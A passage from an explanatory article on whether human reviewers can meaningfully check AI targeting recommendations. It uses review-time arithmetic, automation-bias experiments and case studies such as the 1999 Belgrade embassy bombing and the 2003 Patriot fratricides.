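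The Senate's version would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks but, as NOTUS points out, does not specify what that judgment would involve. It would extend the directive's undefined standard from weapons to software, where an approval can be even quicker and further from the target. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. Just Security found that nearly all of the six separate Senate bills require some form of human control, but none specifies how much time, information and independence an operator needs when hundreds of recommendations arrive at once.

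## How speed and volume reduce the time for review

Simple division gives the average time an operator can spend on each recommendation. If R reviewers at one approval step each work H hours and have N targets to review, the time available per target is:

t = R × H / N

US forces struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to Invezz's *Is AI speeding up war* (2026). Four days is 96 hours, so a single approver's post, staffed in shifts around the clock, would have had 2.9 minutes for each target. Ten such posts sharing the targets would have had 29 minutes for each.

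Extra approval steps do not increase R. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all approve every target, each step has its own average, and the step with the fewest people limits the rest. That is often the last step, because few officers have the authority to approve an attack.

An average over several days also understates the pace on the busiest days. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, notes that the Israeli military announced hitting 1,600 Hezbollah targets in the first 24 hours of its September 2024 campaign in Lebanon, and 280 in a day later that week. A single post reviewing every target would have had an average of 54 seconds for each on the first day and about five minutes on the later day.

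These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. An officer might spend an hour on an apartment block and ten seconds on a runway. The figures also leave out any checking before the operation began. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, said that staff had already chosen some of the targets for the Iran strikes, while others may have been dynamic. If analysts had studied a radar site for months, the approver may only have needed to confirm that nothing had changed. But the 2,000 targets counted are only those struck. Reviewers also spent time on any targets they rejected, so the true average for those four days could have been lower.

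The formula is perhaps more useful for planning, since it also gives the number of reviewers an army needs: R = N × t / H. To give each of the 2,000 targets twenty minutes, the army would need seven posts, or 14 people on twelve-hour shifts. A large military could easily supply 14 people, although they would need the right training and authority. At this pace, a shortage of review time therefore results largely from how many reviewers the military chooses to assign.

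*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that US Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* calculates that this is one decision every 3.6 seconds. Spending twenty minutes reviewing each decision at that rate would require about 333 reviewers working at the same time.

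### How many errors get through

Time matters because a reviewer needs it to find mistakes. The expected number of wrong targets that pass review is:

errors passed = N × e × (1 − d)

If 5% of 2,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers receive 100 wrong targets. If they catch 80% of these, 20 get through, and if they catch 10%, 90 do. These percentages are illustrative, and how machine advice affects the share of errors people catch is a question for experiments.

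The number of targets appears in both formulas. If an army doubles it without adding reviewers, they receive twice as many errors and have half the time to find each one. Total errors can therefore rise even when the software is more accurate than the analysts it replaced. Suppose those analysts used to produce 400 targets in the same period, and 10% were wrong:

| Targets | Share wrong | Catch rate | Errors passed |
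|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 80% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 80% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 10% | 90 |

With five times as many targets, the error rate must fall to a fifth of its old level to keep the number of missed errors the same, assuming reviewers catch the same share of errors as before. If their catch rate drops to 10%, the error rate would have to fall below half a percent.

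The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* judges American and Israeli systems far better than their predecessors at minimising civilian casualties per strike. When armed forces cite their accuracy per strike, however, the total number of casualties could still be rising. The total is not always the fairer measure. If an army would have attacked the same 2,000 targets anyway, only more slowly, better accuracy means fewer mistakes overall. The total rises only if the software leads the army to attack more targets than it otherwise would, and even then someone could argue that the additional strikes shortened the war.

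### What a reviewer sees in the time available

A reviewer can check a target better in three minutes with the original video than in three minutes with the software's summary, which may be coherent but omit a playground at the edge of the frame. In an account from GZERO Media (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". He could see little of why the machine had flagged each target, so more time would not have helped him much unless he could also see more of the evidence. This single anecdote does not establish how common the problem is.

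CSET also warns that officers, who learn to double-check what they receive, may stop doing so if they believe the system already cross-checks everything, even though software ought to make double-checking easier.

### Approvers who rely on the same source

Adding approvers helps less when they all consult the same faulty database, because they will tend to miss the same errors. If three reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, only about six of 100 wrong targets will get past all three. In the worst case, they all miss the same errors and 40 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

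The best-documented example predates targeting AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 metres away. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) explains that an intelligence officer had the agency's street address but needed coordinates. The officer estimated the position from maps, using a land-navigation technique too imprecise for air strikes, and picked the wrong building.

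The CIA then discussed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. Reviewers at the US military's European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the target. The CIA called this a "circular process". Staff also looked for protected buildings nearby and found none, because every database still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.

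In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre (1999) told Congress that approvers normally assumed a target's location was correct. The target folder in this case did not say how the location had been determined, and Hamre thought senior officers would have questioned the location if it had. He suggested that such folders describe the method, with a higher standard for city office buildings than for something as recognisable as an oil refinery.

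The only person who raised a doubt was an intelligence officer who came across the nomination by chance and remembered, from information he had seen years earlier, that the headquarters was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the attack and found evidence that evening, but he could not pass it on before leaving for a training course. When he called again on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way. Some US officials knew where the embassy was, but nobody had consulted them.

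A shortage of time does not explain this failure very well. NATO attacked about 900 targets in 78 days, so a single approver working around the clock would have had about two hours for each. Hamre said this was the only one of the 900 that staff had misidentified during target development. The process therefore usually worked, but extra reviewers added little protection when it failed.

Something similar seems to have happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. Haste may also have contributed. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored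 intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

Modern targeting software could reduce this problem or make it worse. It can connect databases that used to be separate, so a note like the one from 2019 would have a better chance of reaching an approver. But it also shows everyone the same display. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, praised Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for users from operators in the field to the president. If a label on that display is wrong, an analyst, a lawyer and a general may all approve the target because of the same error.

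### Deadlines set by the target or by superiors

Extra reviewers do not help much when a target is about to move. Suppose a rocket launcher will stay in place for ten minutes and staff need six to find and identify it. The approver then has at most four minutes, even if nine colleagues are free to help. In 2000 the head of the US Air Combat Command, John Jumper, wanted to reduce the time to destroy such emerging targets to "single-digit minutes". At that speed, staff have to get nearly all the time for review by making the earlier steps faster.

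*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes an inherent scarcity of time. Its example is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner and give leaders more time to decide. But even a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to verify the detection, which could use up the time gained.

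They contrast this with induced scarcity, when superiors expect people to keep pace with the machine. Their example is Israel's targeting in Gaza, where an anonymous source told journalists that staff "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Under that incentive, a reviewer who spends an hour establishing that a target is wrong appears to have wasted the hour. A building that will still be there tomorrow doesn't need to be reviewed this quickly, so commanders could remove the pressure.

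Leaders may also unintentionally leave too little time for review. CSET warns that a capable system can lead them to underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgment still requires.

### Can automation free time for judgment?

Supporters of these systems argue that they do the tedious work and leave the decisions to people. According to Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds and that a human always makes the final decision. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analysis.

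This is a good argument, because much of the old work did little to improve decisions. Before Project Maven, according to Stanley, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. An analyst in the fifteenth hour is unlikely to review the video carefully. Planning also involves a lot of clerical work. Staff now need 12 to 18 hours to assign aircraft to a day's missions, and CSET estimates that software could cut this to a few hours, including human review. In its example of ammunition deliveries, planners could use the saved time to respond faster or to examine plans for longer.

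The same choice arises in targeting. Suppose, with invented figures, that each target takes 50 minutes of searching and paperwork and ten minutes of judgment, and that software cuts the searching and paperwork to five minutes. With the same staff time, a commander could keep the number of targets the same and allow 55 minutes of judgment for each, or process four times as many with ten minutes each. The second option works only if the people who used to search can also judge. If one officer still approves every target, that officer's time per target falls from ten minutes to two and a half.

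It is also unclear how much of the searching is clerical. The British military blog Wavell Room argues that slowness helps throughout the process, because people see more and think of more options. It says the claim that faster preparation leaves more time for "tactical patience" (slowing down to reduce civilian casualties) is too simple. For example, an analyst who watches a compound all day may notice children arriving in the afternoon, which an approver with an extra twenty minutes in the morning would miss.

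Automation can improve review only if commanders decide how to use the time it saves. They would probably need to set a minimum review time for each kind of target and let it limit how many targets go forward each day, even when the software has identified more. Some of the analysts who no longer search for targets should become reviewers, with access to the original evidence and at least one source the software did not use. Their superiors should not rate them by the number of targets they approve. Under these limits, some real targets will escape while awaiting review, so commanders might reasonably keep a faster procedure for launchers that are about to fire.

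Reviewers should also spend some of the time on questions that software does not settle. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful attack may still divide a coalition or turn a local community against the troops who depend on it. Summers thinks Western forces cannot keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments humans should still make.

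There is little public evidence on what forces have done with the time they saved, and most of it concerns output. Probasco reports that in the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Most of the time saved evidently went into reducing the size of the cell. Probasco does not report how long the 20 spent checking each target or how many wrong ones they rejected, so it is unclear from the comparison whether their review was better or worse. In one encouraging example of human attention, soldiers in the exercises noticed that an algorithm was performing less well as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it.

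Later figures are also mostly about volume. According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He said the tools amplify human judgment, but gave no figures for how long people spent on review or how many mistakes they caught.

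## What experiments show about people who review machine advice

Armed forces have published very little about how often their reviewers catch a mistaken target, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. Psychologists have run them since the 1990s, first with students in simulated cockpits and more recently with doctors, army cadets and Israeli military personnel. Many participants followed wrong advice even though they had the information to see that it was wrong. In some of the newer military experiments, participants tended to distrust the machine instead.

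Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a crane because the software labelled it a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a school bus parked behind a real launcher. Requiring a person to approve every recommendation mainly guards against errors of commission, because it does not prompt anyone to look for what the software missed.

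### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint, they had to press the right button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but said that the gauges and the map never did.

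The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the students could have recognised as wrong by looking at another part of the screen. They followed 3.92 of these on average, so they caught about 35%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

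The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpits. If all mistakes had been equally serious, the aid would have been worth having. In targeting, however, bombing a crane is a very different mistake from overlooking a launcher, so software could improve a unit's overall accuracy while increasing the number of mistakes that kill civilians.

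### Missiles, aircraft and a robot adviser

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a new target. Sixty-four students each made two choices from a printed table of missiles and targets, once with ranked recommendations and once without. Half of the students also had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

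The students decided faster with recommendations but were not significantly more accurate. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. This evidence is limited because each student made only one aided decision, although Cummings's 2004 paper on automation bias made the work well known. The set-up was realistic in one useful respect, because the software worked properly but lacked a fact that its user had, which must happen often in war. Cummings and Guerlain decided that their next prototype would list the missiles able to reach a target without recommending one.

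*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who commented on the revision of Directive 3000.09.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. Most then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

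Participants changed 23% of their answers. They were more willing to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. They followed a well-trained analyst more readily than a well-tested AI, but an unproven AI more readily than an unproven analyst.

The best-known result is that participants with a moderate background in AI switched to follow the algorithm most often, 25% of the time. The rate was about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

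This curve shows how often people switched, including switches to the right answer, so it does not measure how often they made mistakes. Participants also had good reason to want help. With no time limit, they correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, when guessing would have produced 2.5. The high end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

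*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants watched eight images flash past, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they could revise their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its advice was random. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

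In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so 67% of the time. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72% before the robot's input to 54% after it disagreed, and online it fell from 65% to 41%. A plain machine that displayed its assessments in a text box was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

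The participants deferred to the robot selectively. They were more likely to do so when they were unsure or had been wrong at first, and less likely when they had identified the people as civilians. But they could check its advice only against their memory of a symbol that had appeared for two thirds of a second. This made them more like an officer who sees only a brief summary of a target than one who can replay the video.

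### Military participants and rejected advice

People can also trust software too little. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment, even when there is good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

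Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training in AI explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly compared with the public's 52%, although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested rather than still in testing. They cared less about whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm.

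The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably far too high. It should include only trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, but it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round had an AI adviser, so about 524 trials should have had AI advice. The paper counts 516, although the AI would have disagreed with the cadet in only about half of them. The rates for wrong advice have a related problem, because a participant who had already made the same mistake as the AI would count as having resisted it.

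A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel provides stronger evidence of aversion. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, and concluded that this contradicted widespread fears of automation bias.

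This is probably the most relevant experiment so far, because both the people and the software resembled those in real targeting. It counts against ARI's claim that automation bias and short decision times "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. But some participants may have refused because they did not want to kill civilians, whatever they thought of the algorithm. A cautious reviewer may also reject correct and mistaken recommendations alike, so reluctance does not show skill at finding errors.

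Two smaller studies also found people sceptical of machines. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer-science students tended to disagree with cybersecurity recommendations from an AI, though those who knew more about security were more inclined to agree. *Robots in the moral loop* followed 62 cadets for three months as they received advice on ethical dilemmas. None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. When they agreed with the robot, they gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

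The cadets may not have known what influenced them, so their accounts are weak evidence that the robot had no effect. The accounts are also consistent with what researchers call selective adherence, in which people accept advice that suits what they already believe. In targeting, this could be as dangerous as general deference. An officer who thinks a district is full of fighters may accept a poor recommendation there but carefully examine a better one elsewhere.

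### Doctors and language models

Medicine offers better evidence about qualified professionals than military research does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

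| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These specialists were doing familiar work with the original image in front of them, so a lack of evidence or skill cannot fully explain their errors.

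AI advice can still make reviewers more accurate. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

Unlike these older aids, language models can argue for their recommendations in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this makes people more deferential, but found no study that tested the idea directly. A randomised trial summarised in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found significant automation bias among physicians using a language model, even when the model was wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced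 physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

A person can also make a model's answers worse. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment with logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. People answered 10% more accurately with a language model's help. But when the researchers made the model right half the time, people using it were 4% less accurate than the model alone. They evidently could not tell which of its answers were right.

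### What makes people more or less deferential

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because someone who has checked 500 correct recommendations has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. An army therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors as its software improves. If an update cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 2%, but reviewers relax and catch 50% of the errors instead of 80%, just as many errors get through as before.

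Automation bias also increases when a recommendation is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a particular problem when software has singled out a person by their habits, because a reviewer cannot confirm the match from a picture.

Horowitz and Kahn consider the effects of time pressure well established by earlier research. In their experiment, people changed their answers on the AI's advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. These rounds hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so time pressure was not the only possible cause. In another experiment, on planning Tomahawk strikes, people under time pressure used the automation more often but did not clearly change how they solved the problem.

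Knowing the job well usually makes people less deferential to machine advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched on the AI's advice 18% of the time, while those who identified none switched more than 25% of the time. But years of experience with a reliable machine may have a drawback. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a simulator study in which more experienced airline pilots were more prone to errors of omission, possibly because they had learned to rely on the cockpit's warnings.

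Just telling people that they are responsible seems to do little. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which researchers emphasised that the user was responsible for the final decision, but this brought no improvement. People's own sense of responsibility may matter more. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation does not show which came first. But an officer who might face a court-martial has a stronger reason to check than anyone in a hiring experiment.

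### Countermeasures that researchers have tested

The obvious remedies worked poorly in Skitka's second experiment, which used the same flight task. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, in which one student acted as co-pilot and helped to watch the instruments while doing arithmetic problems. Some students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid, told another that they must, and taught a third about automation bias and how to avoid it.

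Neither the second person nor the on-screen reminder reduced errors. Students who had to verify followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 in the ordinary group. Those who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59, a real improvement but still 43% of the wrong instructions. No measure reduced errors of omission. The reminder's failure is particularly relevant to targeting software, where designers could easily add a box for the operator to tick.

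The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2021 study in which explanations did not improve accuracy over predictions alone, and a 2025 study in which people given explanations overestimated a language model's accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations occasionally make people trust wrong recommendations more.

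These results may differ because the studies used different kinds of explanation. An explanation that points to a launch tube in a particular image gives the reviewer something to check, while a persuasive paragraph may only make the recommendation sound better. Some evidence supports giving people more information and less argument. In a 2024 study by Marusich and colleagues, people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. In the hiring study, separate ratings on several factors worked better than a single overall score.

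Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Killing is a much graver decision, and a first answer is clearly not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants all answered before the robot gave its advice, yet they changed their answers most of the time when its advice differed. They might have done so even more often without that step, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Recording first answers does at least let an army see how often its software changes people's minds, and whether for better or worse.

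Warnings about errors may also help. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased aid kept making its mistakes after they no longer had it. The 2026 experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that warnings reduced this carry-over. The carry-over matters for targeting because a unit might assume that its analysts could go back to working independently whenever the software failed.

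Training could go further and let people see the software fail. Lyell and Coiera's review indirectly supports this, since it found that people were more careful with aids whose accuracy varied. But trainees may conclude that the software is useless. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust an AI more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. Trainers would do better to teach which cases the software gets wrong, such as cranes filmed at dusk, than to encourage general suspicion.

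The most drastic remedy is to remove the recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder on aids that advised pilots how to deal with ice. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots without an aid, and those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and leave the decision to the pilot. In targeting, the equivalent might be a display that marks every large vehicle without saying which ones are launchers. Reviewers would have to judge for themselves, but the army would lose much of the speed it bought the software to gain.

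### From the experiments to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public were suitable participants because identifying aircraft was a junior task and there was no reason to expect real operators to do it differently. Their later experiment with cadets weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. Online experiments can still show tendencies that trained people may share, such as deferring more when a task is hard, but they cannot establish how often a targeting cell would catch wrong advice. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

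The cadets are a better but still imperfect comparison. They were students who took a survey, typically for 12 minutes, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They had not spent months with a system that was nearly always right, and no commander was waiting for their answer. Kahn and colleagues would like similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. Some research has reached more senior people but does not necessarily test their behaviour. For example, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI.

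Professional training may reduce automation bias, but it does not remove it. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that interface design in Airbus and Boeing cockpits contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots. The results for radiologists also suggest that training does not remove the bias.

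Experimenters also include far more errors than a working system should produce. The advice was wrong in about half of the aircraft trials and for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, so participants had many chances to notice that it was unreliable. A targeting officer might see one wrong recommendation in fifty and get no feedback on most of the others, so real reviewers could be less alert than the experiments suggest. But they may have better training, more information and colleagues to consult, and it is hard to know how far these advantages compensate.

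Most of the military experiments also tested individuals, whereas armed forces work through orders and procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants can lead to bad decisions even when no individual is biased. An officer who approves every target because a superior wants 200 by morning may know that some are wrong, and training on automation bias would not help much.

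The largest gap in this evidence concerns errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses something the software did not mark. For example, a reviewer may correctly confirm that a truck is a launcher but miss the family sheltering beside it. The aircraft experiments could not measure these errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In Holbrook's experiment, too, the robot always gave advice. Much of the available evidence on trained crews making decisions in combat comes from inquiries into accidents, including those involving the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems.

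## Two air-defence cases with official inquiries

In March and April 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot missile batteries accepted a computer's mistake and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computer had the airliner's altitude right, but the crew reported it wrongly.

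### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot sorts the objects on its radar into aircraft and various kinds of missile, largely by how they fly, and shows each one to the crew as a symbol. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), one crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003 when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, heading straight at them. They checked it with IFF (identification friend or foe), which prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The object was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait, and both of its crew were killed.

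The crew had almost no reason to doubt the computer's classification. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the British inquiry thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. The Tornado matched the criteria as it descended. Its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning only that it was cut off from its headquarters.

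The Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. Waiting could have prevented the mistake even if the crew had learned nothing more about the target, but it might have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

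### Three posts that made the same mistake

On 2 April, two Patriot batteries and a command centre mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command. One battery reported a missile, and the command centre labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later the other battery, which was closer to the front, detected the same object and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered the launch of two Patriot missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

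This resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where extra reviewers added little because they relied on the same source. The F/A-18 case may have been worse. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. If that happened here, the second battery helped create the track it seemed to confirm. Central Command's summary did not explain the error.

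The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Even if Patriot had misclassified only one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, crews would have faced about ten false missiles, slightly more than the real ones.

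The board identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would be appropriate for a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

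*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that after the shootdowns, crews needed specific permission from the Air Force before they could fire. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, wrote that this added human control "took Patriot out of the fight", because crews facing a ballistic missile have too little time to ask for permission.

### Who had to act for Patriot to fire

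Accounts differ on which mode the batteries were in. Bode and Watts write that US forces used Patriot in automatic mode. According to CSET, in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The official findings fit CSET's account somewhat better, since the British inquiry says that the crew launched the missile and Central Command says that the command centre ordered the shots. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, has advertised "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". This doesn't help much to settle the question, because an override is usually what a person *on* the loop has.

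If the operator does nothing, the missile launches in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. The Army had trained the crew not to hesitate, which made this difference less important. A researcher quoted by CSET concluded that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". In the terms used earlier, the battery may have been formally semi-autonomous but functionally autonomous.

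The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado "fully trained", which is compatible with this criticism because the training itself was part of the problem. Bode and Watts report that the Army had reduced Patriot crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's automatic mode seemed to have done well. The lieutenant who decided to fire at the Tornado was 22 and fresh out of training.

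### Iran Air Flight 655

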